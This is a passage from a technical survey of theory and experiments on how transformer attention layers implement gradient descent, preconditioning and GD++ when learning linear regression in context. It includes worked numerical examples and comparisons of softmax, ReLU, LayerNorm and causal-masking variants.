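The optimal preconditioner also depends on the teachers. Mahankali and colleagues study the case where the teachers' covariance is the inverse of the inputs' covariance, so every direction contributes equally to the labels. A change of coordinates then reduces the problem to the equal-variance case, and the optimal preconditioner is an exact multiple of the inverse of the inputs' covariance. For the same two variances and negligible noise, the multipliers become 0.77 and 3.08. The inputs are the same as in the table, but the best algorithm is different because the layer adapts to the whole family of tasks.

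### Whether training reaches the optimum

These theorems describe the lowest point of the outer loss but do not show that training reaches it, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes about the result of Ahn and colleagues. The outer loss is not convex, so gradient-based training could in principle get stuck elsewhere.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett close this gap in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. They prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on an unlimited supply of prompts converges to the preconditioner of Theorem 1. Their proof requires all the entries that the solution does not use to start at exactly zero, where they remain, and the rest to start small and in a balanced form. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues used Adam and ordinary random weights, so they cover conditions that the proof does not.

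The same paper calculates that when test prompts are longer than training prompts, the error in excess of the best linear predictor is at most of order $1/M+1/N^2$, where $M$ is the test length and $N$ the training length. The second term remains however long the test prompt is, because training has fixed the shrinkage suited to length $N$ in the weights. A layer trained on prompts of 20 examples in 5 dimensions would predict $20/26$ of the correct answer however many examples it received, which leaves an error of 0.27.

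Training can also be slow to make progress. Among ten random seeds, von Oswald and colleagues saw some runs make virtually no progress for a long time before the loss dropped suddenly to that of a gradient step. With two attention heads instead of one, all the runs converged quickly. In a variant with a feed-forward network, 8,192 fixed tasks, and some tuning of the learning rate and batch size, the loss on new tasks rose sharply before falling almost to the level of gradient descent.

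Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain the long plateau in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. The layer multiplies its value weights by its key and query weights, so when all of them are near zero, the gradient for each is near zero too. They show that zero is an unstable resting point for the weights, and that the time to escape from it grows with the logarithm of one over the initial weight scale, so larger initial weights shorten the plateau.

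After the plateau, the loss falls in one drop or several, depending on how the layer stores its keys and queries. It drops once if a single matrix replaces the product $W_K^{\top}W_Q$, as in most of the theory. Practical transformers keep separate key and query matrices, usually of low rank, which makes the loss fall in stages. In the extreme case of rank one, each head learns one eigenvector of the input covariance, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue, and the time to learn an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ scales with $1/\lambda^2$. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four heads, 31 examples and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula predicts successive loss levels of 1, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and the simulated runs levelled off at these values. Higher ranks merge some of the stages. In eight dimensions, ranks 1, 2 and 4 gave eight, four and two clear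 plateaus.

A layer whose training stops early therefore takes a gradient step in some directions and ignores the others. Zhang and colleagues identify this with principal component regression, which fits a linear model using only the directions of greatest variance. They describe the fully trained layer as approximately performing least squares. Its matrix is the one in Theorem 1, so the same function is also one preconditioned gradient step. The least-squares description fits best when prompts are long. In their example, the trained layer still has an error of 0.14, where least squares would have none.

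The order of the stages depends on the optimiser as much as on the layer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the same layer under a spectral optimiser, which evens out the size of a weight update across directions, and finds that all the heads learn at the same time. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that when training begins from a suitably simple starting point, the directions never change, and training only adjusts how strongly the layer scales each one.

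### How much the architecture decides

The agreement between theory and experiment is impressive, but a layer with so few options may have had nothing else to find. Multiplying out the layer with the query masked shows how few there are. Let $\beta=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. Every prediction that any weights can produce is a sum of terms of the following kinds:

- terms with the inputs but no labels, which have the form $u^{\top}S B x_{\text{query}}$ for some vector $u$ and matrix $B$;
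- terms with the average squared label, multiplied by a linear function of $x_{\text{query}}$;
- terms with $\beta$ once, which together have the form $\beta^{\top}A\,x_{\text{query}}$ for some matrix $A$.

In the training data, a teacher $w$ and its opposite $-w$ are equally likely, and swapping them flips the sign of the correct answer. Terms without labels, or with squared labels, stay the same under this swap, so they cannot help on average and only add error. The best layer must therefore predict $\beta^{\top}A\,x_{\text{query}}$, which is a gradient step from zero with $A$ as the preconditioner. If the data distribution is also the same in every direction, $A$ must be a multiple of the identity, and training only has to determine the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar description in a different way. They show that when the unneeded entries are zero, the layer is a linear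 network whose input features are the products of the entries of $\beta$ and $x_{\text{query}}$.

So training doesn't really discover the form of the solution. Calling the result "preconditioned gradient descent" is not very informative by itself, since the term applies for any matrix $A$. Theorem 1 is more specific, showing that $A$ is a shrunken inverse covariance, which is a sensible choice for regression. Von Oswald and colleagues come close to this view in an appendix, where they suggest that gradient descent is the optimal update for a layer with such limited capacity.

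The strongest support for this reading comes from training on nonlinear labels. Mahankali and colleagues generate the labels with a random function, such as a neural network of any depth with Gaussian weights. The distribution of functions only has to be symmetric under rotations of the input and changes of sign. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, possibly with a different learning rate. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the labels. Since the layer does linear regression even when the task is not linear, the same result on a linear task does not show that training matched the algorithm to the task.

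Changing the distribution of the inputs exposes the same limit. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, each training prompt has its own random variances, so no single matrix can suit them all. When the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are very long, the trained layer's predictions average only a third of the correct value. The paper also trains transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on such prompts in 20 dimensions. These handle changes in the inputs better than the single linear layer does, but they perform worse than least squares when the test variances are nine times as large as in training. The linear layer thus fails because of its size and form rather than its training data. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies a layer with softmax and several heads, and also attributes its ability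 to the architecture and the data distribution together.

Training still had to find the right matrix in a non-convex problem, and the experiments with few tasks show that it does not always do so. Restricted models may also be worth taking seriously because, as Mahankali and colleagues argue, a large language model has to perform many tasks at once and may have little capacity for each. If so, the best solution for a small layer could matter inside a large model. But that depends on how much capacity a large model devotes to one task, which can't be determined from a theorem about a single layer.

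## Several layers: repeated steps, preconditioning and GD++

More layers of linear self-attention allow more gradient steps, which can reduce the large error that remains after a single step. They also widen the range of algorithms that training can produce, because each layer has its own weights and can change the inputs before the next layer processes them.

### How a stack repeats the step

The construction changes only the labels, so the next layer receives a prompt in the same format and can use the same weights. The next layer's value matrix computes the old model's error on the new labels. This equals the updated model's error on the original labels, which is what a second gradient step needs. Von Oswald and colleagues change the sign of the query's answer only once, after the last layer, regardless of how many layers there are.

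In the earlier two-example prompt, the remaining error halves with each layer, as the prediction goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. To see why, let the labels be noiseless, with $y_i=w^{\top}x_i$, and let $S=\frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$ be the data matrix. If $w_k$ is the estimate after $k$ layers, then

$$w-w_{k+1}=(I-\eta S)(w-w_k).$$

In a direction where $S$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, each layer multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda$. In that prompt, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, so each layer halves the error in every direction.

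### A prompt that one learning rate handles badly

Suppose the second input is now smaller, so that the examples are $x_1=(1,0)$ with $y_1=2$, and $x_2=(0,0.5)$ with $y_2=0.5$. The hidden weights are $(2,1)$, so the correct answer for the query $(1,1)$ is 3. The eigenvalues of $S$ are 0.5 and 0.125, and their ratio, the condition number $\kappa$, is 4.

One step with $\eta=1$ gives the weights $(1,\,0.125)$ and predicts 1.125. The first weight is halfway to its target, but the second is only an eighth of the way. A larger learning rate can speed up the second weight, but the first diverges once $\eta$ exceeds 4. The best learning rate for the pair is $\eta=3.2$, at which each layer shrinks both errors to 60 per cent of their previous size. In general, the best fixed learning rate gives a factor of $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ per step, which is close to 1 when $\kappa$ is large.

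A preconditioner solves this prompt in one step. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $S$, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 8, gives the weights $(2,1)$. Two layers with learning rates 2 and 8 also solve it. The rate 2 corrects the first weight completely, and the rate 8 corrects the second.

| Step in each layer | Prediction after one layer | Prediction after two layers | Weights after two layers |
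|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta=1$ in both | 1.125 | 1.73 | (1.5, 0.23) |
| $\eta=3.2$ in both | 3.6 | 1.92 | (1.28, 0.64) |
| $\eta=2$, then $\eta=8$ | 2.25 | 3 | (2, 1) |
| $\eta=8$, then $\eta=2$ | 9 | 3 | (2, 1) |
| Preconditioner with entries 2 and 8 | 3 | 3 | (2, 1) |

Applying the two learning rates in either order gives the same weights because the matrices $I-2S$ and $I-8S$ commute. The exact solutions in the table depend on knowing the eigenvalues for this prompt, whereas trained weights have to work for every prompt.

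### Theorems about the best stack

Ahn and colleagues analyse which steps minimise the outer loss, under various restrictions. Their Lemma 1 covers layers that change only the labels and compare the inputs through a matrix $A_\ell$, which can differ from layer to layer. For any such matrices and any prompt with linear labels, the stack takes one preconditioned step per layer, starting from zero:

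$$w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell-A_\ell\,\nabla L(w_\ell).$$

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, points out that the formula should contain the transpose of $A_\ell$, which matters only if the matrix is not symmetric. The lemma describes what the layers compute and involves no training. Theorems 2 to 4 concern the outer loss.

| Result | Layers | Weights allowed | Inputs and teachers | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
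| Theorem 2 | Two | Layers change labels only; $A_\ell$ symmetric | Both standard Gaussian | Some global minimum has diagonal $A_\ell$ |
| Theorem 3 | Any number | Layers change labels only | Gaussian, with covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Near-critical points with $A_\ell=a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$ |
| Theorem 4 | Any number | Layers also change inputs, through a matrix $B_\ell$ | As in Theorem 3 | Near-critical points with $A_\ell=a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$ and $B_\ell=b_\ell I$ |

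Only Theorem 2 identifies a global minimum, and that minimum is over a restricted set of weights. Ahn and colleagues interpret the diagonal matrices as gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. The theorem does not establish whether these step sizes differ, although the data have the same distribution in every coordinate.

Theorems 3 and 4 are weaker. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the outer loss is zero, and it can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. The theorems prove that the stated family contains points where the gradient is as small as desired, but not necessarily one where it is zero. The argument relies on symmetry. After a change of coordinates that gives the inputs equal variances, rotating them does not alter the distribution of prompts. For any small change to weights in the family, averaging that change over all rotations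 gives another that stays in the family and lowers the loss at least as fast. Gradient flow can therefore remain in the family, and because the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must eventually become tiny. This does not prove that the flow ends at the global minimum, or that training from random weights ever enters the family.

Preconditioning with $\Sigma^{-1}$ resembles Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix. For a linear regression prompt, that matrix is $S$, whereas $\Sigma$ is the average of $S$ over prompts. As in the single-layer case with these teachers, the preconditioner adds no extra shrinkage in the weak directions.

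Ahn and colleagues tested Theorem 3 by training three layers on prompts of 20 examples in 5 dimensions. The input variances were 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 along randomly rotated axes. Over five runs the average loss fell almost to zero, and all three matrices $A_\ell$ converged to multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Their distance from multiples of the identity, which would mean plain gradient descent, did not shrink. For Theorem 4 they used 10 examples and let the layers change the inputs too. The matrices $A_\ell$ behaved in the same way, while $B_0$ and $B_1$ approached multiples of the identity. ($B_2$ has no effect, since no later layer reads the inputs that it changes.)

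A loss near zero leaves little room for a better solution, so these near-critical points are probably close to global minima. But Ahn and colleagues trained only the entries that their theorems allow. In the 20-example experiment, Lemma 1 guarantees that any matrices training produced would have counted as preconditioned gradient descent. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which preconditioner training produces, but it can't test whether training would produce gradient descent rather than a different kind of algorithm.

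### GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues left all the weights free. Their trained stacks generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and they traced the advantage to a change in the inputs. In the original construction the value matrix erases the input. If it keeps the input and $P$ multiplies that part by $-\gamma$, the head that takes the gradient step also makes the change

$$x_j\leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

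to every input, including the query's. Here the columns of $X$ are the context inputs, so $XX^{\top}=NS$. Von Oswald and colleagues call the combination GD++. It needs one extra number per layer, $\gamma$, and no extra attention head.

Changing the inputs does not spoil the regression problem. Write $H=I-\gamma XX^{\top}$ and suppose that $H$ has an inverse. Then $w^{\top}x=(H^{-1}w)^{\top}(Hx)$, so the labels are still a linear function of the new inputs, with different weights, and the query still has the same answer. What changes is the difficulty of the problem. The eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$ go from $\lambda$ to

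$$\lambda\,(1-\gamma\lambda)^2 ,$$

which shrinks large eigenvalues much more than small ones as long as $\gamma\lambda$ stays well below 1.

In the prompt above, $XX^{\top}$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25. With $\gamma=0.5$, the inputs become $(0.5,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.4375)$, the query becomes $(0.5,\,0.875)$, and the condition number drops from 4 to 1.3. With a learning rate of 1, the first layer still predicts 1.125, because only the next layer uses the new inputs. A second layer with a learning rate of 9 then brings the implied weights on the original inputs to $(2.125,\,0.879)$, both within 0.13 of the truth. After the same first step, a second step of plain gradient descent, at its best learning rate, leaves both weights off by 0.54.

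The second learning rate has to be large partly because the transformation makes the inputs smaller. Ahn and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 10-example experiment, where the matrices $A_\ell$ grew from the first layer to the last. They attribute this growth to the better conditioning of the later inputs.

Von Oswald and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$ for 10,000 prompts of 25 examples. The smallest was 0.097 and the largest 7.712, a ratio of about 80. A trained two-layer model had learned $\gamma=0.099$. With this value, the smallest eigenvalue barely changes, to 0.095, and the largest falls to 0.43. Eigenvalues near 3.4 become the new largest, at 1.5, so the ratio falls to about 16. To reduce the error in the worst direction to 1 per cent of its starting value, plain gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate needs about 180 steps at a ratio of 80 and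 fewer than 40 at a ratio of 16. These figures overstate the problem for a typical prompt, because the two extreme eigenvalues come from the whole set of prompts and need not occur in the same one.

Increasing $\gamma$ to about 0.13 would reduce the largest eigenvalue almost to zero, and the layer would erase the direction that carried the most information. The trained values of $\gamma$ keep $\gamma\lambda$ below 1 for every eigenvalue observed. They fall from 0.179 for prompts of 10 examples to 0.029 for prompts of 100, as the eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$ grow.

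GD++ differs from the preconditioners in Theorem 3 because it uses the current prompt's inputs. Although $\gamma$ is fixed, the matrix $XX^{\top}$ changes with the prompt. In the original coordinates, the second layer multiplies the gradient by $H^2$, which therefore also depends on the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the transformation resembles a heavily truncated series for a matrix inverse.

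Repeating the transformation makes it far more powerful. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove that with suitable settings GD++ comes within a relative error $\epsilon$ of the least-squares prediction in a number of layers of order

$$\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon).$$

Plain gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps. The eigenvalue formula explains both terms in the bound for GD++. When $\kappa$ is large, setting $\gamma=1/(3\lambda_{\max})$ reduces the largest eigenvalue to four ninths of its value and hardly changes the smallest, so the condition number more than halves in every layer. Once the eigenvalues are close together, the same choice brings them together much faster, because the curve $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ is flat at $\lambda=1/(3\gamma)$. For example, with $\gamma=1/3$, eigenvalues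 of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 become 0.441, 0.444 and 0.441, so a spread of 10 per cent on either side shrinks to less than 1 per cent. The next layer roughly squares the spread again. When all the eigenvalues are equal, one ordinary gradient step reaches the solution.

Vladymyrov and colleagues therefore classify GD++ as a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that trained transformers match the convergence rate of Iterative Newton, which repeatedly improves an estimate of a matrix inverse. Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that the second-order behavior of GD++ may explain this match. Their theorem shows only that suitable settings exist, and these depend on the range of the eigenvalues. Still, the term "gradient descent" only loosely describes a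 procedure that converges this fast.

### Comparing trained stacks with GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues began with the simplest stack, a looped transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly with the same weights. They trained one that applied its layer twice and compared it with two steps of gradient descent and two steps of GD++, using the same measures as for the single layer.

The trained loop had a lower loss than plain gradient descent. Early in training, its implicit weight vectors pointed in much the same direction as those of plain gradient descent, but they later became less aligned. GD++ with one learning rate and one $\gamma$ matched the trained loop almost perfectly, both on ordinary prompts and on prompts with rescaled inputs or teachers. Averaging the trained and constructed weights, after the same scale correction as before, did not raise the loss. A loop of ten applications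 gave similar results.

Five layers with separate weights reached a loss close to zero, lower than that of the loop of ten. Matching them with GD++ required ten numbers, a learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the two sets of weights now raised the loss, except with some random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues explain that scale factors in different layers affect one another, while the simple correction treats each layer separately. For example, a layer that shrinks the inputs more can precede one with a higher learning rate.

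Averaging can fail even between two correct solutions. Ahn and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that when the layers change only the labels and each $A_\ell$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, exchanging the weights of two layers leaves the outer loss unchanged. In the earlier table's example, learning rates of 2 and 8 give the same prediction of 3 in either order. Averaging the two solutions gives a rate of 5 in both layers, which predicts −1.64. The failed averaging test is therefore weak evidence against GD++. However, it leaves the five-layer result supported only by matching predictions, whereas the single-layer and looped results also have matching weights.

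For layers with separate weights, the agreement also weakens as the inputs move away from the training range, while the looped models still match well. Deeper models were unstable in training, so von Oswald and colleagues limited every token entry to values between −10 and 10, in both the trained models and the gradient-descent comparisons. This limit caps the loss on very large inputs, which makes the curves there less informative.

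Their largest comparison of this kind used a 12-layer transformer, with four linear attention heads and a feed-forward network in each layer. Its predictions also closely resembled those of 12 GD++ steps. They hypothesise from this that transformers with several heads and feed-forward networks still approximate GD++.

### What a loop loses by sharing its weights

Ahn and colleagues found that the layers' preconditioners are multiples of the same matrix, so it seems natural to use one matrix throughout. Ott examines a loop of two applications in two dimensions, with standard Gaussian inputs and teachers and layers that change only the labels. This case is small enough to solve exactly. With fewer than 15 context examples, the best matrix is a multiple of the identity, which means two plain gradient steps with the same learning rate. From 15 examples on, the best matrices have the form

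$$A=\begin{pmatrix} a & k\\ -k & a\end{pmatrix},\qquad k\neq 0,$$

so the layer rotates the gradient as well as rescaling it. For 50 examples, Ott's formulas give $a\approx0.93$ and $k\approx0.11$, a rotation of about 7 degrees.

The prompt with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.125 suggests why a rotation could be useful even for data that look the same in every direction. Separate layers can solve this prompt with learning rates of 2 and 8, but a loop has to use the same rate twice, and the best rate without a rotation leaves 36 per cent of each weight's error. If the loop instead multiplies the gradient by the matrix with $a=3.2$ and $k=2.4$, the first application gives the weights $(3.5,\,-2)$ and predicts 1.5, and the second gives $(2,\,1)$ and predicts 3. Two applications remove all the error because the error matrix $I-AS$, though not zero itself, squares to zero. The rotation thus recovers some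 of the flexibility lost by sharing weights.

Ott also fitted a formula to numerical experiments for the prompt length at which the rotation first appears:

$$n_{\mathrm{crit}}=6.95+0.45\,d+12.67\,\frac{d^{1.44}}{L^{2.43}},$$

where $d$ is the dimension and $L$ the number of applications. Two applications in 10 dimensions would need about 76 examples. Von Oswald and colleagues used 10, so it is no surprise that GD++ without rotation matched their two-layer loop, although their inputs were uniform and their layers could also transform the inputs.

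### When the noise level varies

Some of the match with GD++ may come from the architecture. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of a linear transformer makes a prediction of the form $w_\ell^{\top}x_{\text{query}}$, which is linear in the query even though $w_\ell$ can depend on the context in complicated ways. The proof holds for any weights, trained or random, so finding a linear model inside such a network is not evidence that training discovered one. The layers also cannot represent a function as simple as the square of one input coordinate.

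A stack of layers can still work in several ways within that limit. Vladymyrov and colleagues study layers whose combined matrices $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ are diagonal and treat all input coordinates alike. Four coefficients then fully describe each layer, even one with many heads. The sums below run over the context examples, using their values at that layer.

| Coefficient | Amount added to token $j$ | Effect |
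|---|---|---|
| $\omega_{yx}$ | $\omega_{yx}\big(\sum_i y_ix_i\big)^{\top}x_j$ to the label | Gradient step |
| $\omega_{xx}$ | $\omega_{xx}\,XX^{\top}x_j$ to the input | Better conditioning |
| $\omega_{yy}$ | $\omega_{yy}\big(\sum_i y_i^2\big)\,y_j$ to the label | Rescaling of the labels |
| $\omega_{xy}$ | $\omega_{xy}\,y_j\sum_i y_ix_i$ to the input | Step size that depends on the noise |

GD++ uses only $\omega_{yx}$ and $\omega_{xx}$. To find out whether a trained model would use the others, Vladymyrov and colleagues gave each prompt its own level of label noise. Ridge regression is still the best predictor, but its penalty is the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which the model now has to estimate from the prompt. With $n$ examples and a data matrix close to its average, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weights by about $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. For 20 examples, this factor is 0.95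 if $\sigma=1$ and 0.44 if $\sigma=5$, so the same amount of shrinkage can't suit both noise levels.

The two unused coefficients can supply the adjustment. Noise makes the labels larger, so a negative $\omega_{yy}$ shrinks the predictions more in noisy prompts. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that for two possible noise levels and very long prompts, a gradient step followed by one such rescaling reaches the optimal ridge solution. The coefficient $\omega_{xy}$ works over two layers. It mixes the labels into the inputs, and the next gradient step then has an effective learning rate proportional to

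$$1+\omega_{xy}\sum_i r_i^2 ,$$

where the $r_i$ are the errors that least squares leaves on the context examples. If $\omega_{xy}$ is negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps. This approximation ignores a further preconditioning effect of the same term. Vladymyrov and colleagues also show that the full set of updates resembles gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones.

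The models had one to seven layers and were trained on prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions. One version had unrestricted matrices, another had diagonal ones, and a third could use only the two GD++ coefficients. With noise levels $\sigma$ drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum, the GD++ version did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty for all prompts, and adding layers did not help it adapt to different noise levels. With two layers, the other two versions also behaved as if there were a single noise level, but with three or more they improved across the whole range.

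With four layers and a maximum $\sigma$ of at least 4, the less restricted models outperformed a ridge regression method that estimated the noise from the least-squares errors. With five or more layers, they matched or beat a version of that method with two extra tuned parameters. These comparisons are demanding because ridge regression can invert a matrix directly, which linear attention cannot do. When Vladymyrov and colleagues replaced the inversion with ordinary gradient descent, the noise-estimating method needed about 100 iterations to converge.

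GD++ describes the trained model well when the noise level is constant or zero, but training finds a different algorithm when another algorithm works better for the task, so a stack of linear layers doesn't have to compute GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues still describe the result as a variant of preconditioned gradient descent. That is accurate for the $\omega_{yx}$ part, but it uses the term loosely for a layer that rescales its predictions according to the size of the labels.

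What the model learns also depends on the noise levels in its training data. When $\sigma$ was always 1 or 3 during training, the model with unrestricted matrices had the lower error at those two levels, but the diagonal model did better at levels not used in training.

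## From linear attention to a standard transformer

The linear stacks in the previous section are much simpler than a standard transformer. Each token holds an input together with its label, attention has no softmax, every context example can draw on every other, and the labels depend linearly on the inputs. Most of the models also lack LayerNorm, which rescales each token before attention. Language models have none of these simplifications, so it matters which parts of the construction still work without them.

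### Separate tokens for inputs and labels

An ordinary sequence has $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on in separate tokens. The gradient step multiplies each input by its own label, so a transformer first has to put the two in the same token. Von Oswald and colleagues state in their Proposition 3 that one attention head can do this. In their construction, each token's positional encoding is a vector with a single 1 that marks the token's place in the sequence. The key matrix extracts this encoding and the query matrix extracts it shifted by one position, so a token has a score of 1 with its right-hand neighbour and 0 with every other token. The value matrix copies the neighbour's content into the slot that held the positional encoding. The token for $x_i$ then becomes $(x_i, y_i)$, and the next layer can take a gradient step.

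The same head also joins each label to the following input, which is the wrong pair for regression. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using a second head to erase the wrongly paired tokens. For language, they consider the extra pairs desirable because any two tokens could be an input and an output.

The proposition covers both linear and softmax attention, but with softmax the copy is only approximate. If the neighbour has a score of 1 and the other twenty tokens have scores of 0, the neighbour gets 12 per cent of the attention weight. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises this to 99.9 per cent.

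To see whether training finds such a mechanism, von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on alternating input and label tokens. Its loss reached that of one gradient step, not two, and training took about ten times as long. They also measured how strongly the first layer's output for each token depended on the other tokens. Just before the loss dropped, this output became sensitive to the next token and to no other. They conclude that the first layer copies and the second takes the gradient step. The timing is good evidence for the copying, but the only evidence for the gradient step is that the losses match.

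The experiment failed when both layers were linear and worked only with softmax in the first layer. According to Proposition 3, linear attention can copy exactly, so the obstacle was training rather than what linear attention can represent. Softmax suits copying, which requires selecting one token and ignoring the rest.

The construction also copies from a later token to an earlier one, which a left-to-right model cannot do. Such a model would have to copy each input forward into its label's token instead, which works equally well for the gradient step.

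### Softmax and ReLU attention

Softmax alters the dot products that the construction uses as scores. For small scores $s_i$ we can calculate the effect by replacing $\exp(s_i)$ with $1+s_i$. If $\bar s$ is the average score and $\bar y$ the average label, the softmax-weighted sum of the labels is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{softmax}(s)_i\,y_i\;\approx\;\bar y+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\bar y)\,s_i .$$

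The first term is an offset that does not depend on the query. The second is a gradient step from zero, except that the average label is subtracted from each label. A single head cannot remove the offset, and von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained layer with one softmax head did not match the loss of a gradient step, even after they tuned the learning rate and the initial weights.

A second head can cancel the offset if its scores have the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output. The earlier prompt had inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels 2 and −1. If the query is $(1,0)$ and the first head's scores are 0.1 times the dot products, the first head outputs 0.575 and a head with the opposite scores outputs 0.425. Subtracting the second output from the first removes the average label, 0.5, which both contain, and leaves 0.15. Multiplying by 5 to undo the small scores gives a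 prediction of 0.75.

A plain gradient step with $\eta=1$ predicts 1 for this query. The gap comes from measuring the labels from their average. The derivation by von Oswald and colleagues omits this because it treats the softmax denominators as a common factor. In long prompts with inputs centred on zero, the average label is close to zero, so the gap nearly disappears.

Two heads brought the trained layer much closer to gradient descent, in both its loss and its implicit weight vectors, though linear attention was still closer. In the trained weights, the off-diagonal entries of the two heads' score matrices had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, so the sum of the matrices was almost exactly diagonal, as the construction requires. He et al. later found a similar pattern of opposite heads in trained softmax layers. They describe the result as close to "debiased" gradient descent, which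 fits the expansion above.

He and colleagues also report that softmax layers work on prompts longer than those in training, while linear layers do not. The softmax denominator has one term per example, so the layer automatically divides by the prompt's length. The linear construction instead stores a fixed $\eta/N$ in its weights.

More heads allow a closer approximation. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that softmax attention with several heads and added linear layers can approximate a gradient step on a convex loss to any accuracy, as long as the inputs are bounded. Some such bound is necessary for the squared error. If every entry of every token doubles, a gradient step from zero becomes eight times as large, but a softmax average can never exceed the largest value, which only doubles. (Softmax attention cannot compute an exact square for the same reason.)

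Ahn and colleagues study a different non-linearity, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their Theorem 5 concerns a single layer that applies ReLU to each score separately. The inputs and the hidden weight vectors are standard Gaussian, and the last row of $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ must be zero. Under these conditions, the outer loss has a global minimum at weights of the same form as the construction, with the multiplier

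$$a=\frac{1}{\frac12\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac{d+2}{n}} .$$

The formula for linear attention is the same, except that it lacks the factor of ½. For 20 examples in 5 dimensions, the multiplier is 1.21 with ReLU and 0.77 without. The multiplier is larger with ReLU because ReLU discards about half of the terms in the sum.

The two layers compute different things even though their weights match. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=\tfrac12(s+|s|)$, half of the ReLU layer's output is a gradient step. The other half uses the absolute values of the scores, which on average carry no information about the answer and only add noise. The ReLU layer's expected squared error is $d(1-a/2)$, or 1.97 in this example, compared with 1.15 for linear attention. So the theorem gives the best weights for a ReLU layer, but the layer does not perform a gradient step on the inner loss. Two ReLU heads with opposite signs would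 perform one exactly, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)=s$.

### LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Von Oswald and colleagues placed it before a linear attention layer and again compared the trained model with gradient descent. The model's loss was higher than that of one gradient step, and the alignment was worse. In a two-layer version with LayerNorm only between the layers, the model aligned closely with both gradient descent and GD++, but its loss was still higher than theirs. Adding heads did not help much.

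They suggest that normalising a token loses information about its input and label. For example, LayerNorm turns the queries $(x,0)$ and $(10x,0)$ into the same vector, so a single layer after LayerNorm makes the same prediction for both, although the correct answer for the second is ten times that for the first. This insensitivity to scale helps on inputs much larger than those in training, where the models with LayerNorm did better than gradient descent, whose fixed learning rate is then far too high.

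Von Oswald and colleagues speculate that such losses become negligible in deep and wide transformers, but they do not test this. In their experiments, the close numerical agreement seen in the linear case weakens as soon as they add standard components back.

### Causal masking

Language models usually have a causal mask, which stops each token from using later tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues ran their regression experiments without such a mask between the context examples. In a single layer, the mask does not change the prediction, because the query comes last and can use every example. It matters from the second layer on, because the construction assumes that each layer passes on the residuals of one model fitted to the whole prompt. With a mask, the residual of an early example depends only on that example and those before it.

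A prompt with two one-dimensional examples shows the effect. Let the examples be $(x,y)=(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$, the query 1, and $\eta/N=0.1$. In either order, the first layer raises the prediction from 0 to $0.1\cdot(1\cdot1+0\cdot2)=0.1$ and reduces the residual of $(1,1)$ from 1 to 0.9. The residual of $(2,0)$ depends on the order. If $(1,1)$ comes first, the residual becomes $0-0.1\cdot(1\cdot1\cdot2)=-0.2$, as in ordinary gradient descent. If $(2,0)$ comes first, the mask hides the other example and the residual stays at 0. The second layer then adds $0.1\cdot(0.9-0.2\cdot2)=0.05$ to the prediction if $(1,1)$ comes first and $0.1\cdot0.9=0.09$ if $(2,0)$ does.

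| Prediction for the query | No mask | Mask, (1, 1) first | Mask, (2, 0) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After two layers | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| After three layers | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.271 |
| Limit of many layers | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

When $(1,1)$ comes first, the two-layer result matches gradient descent only by coincidence. The mask prevents the first example from attending to $(2,0)$, but this makes no difference until the third layer because the label of $(2,0)$ is zero.

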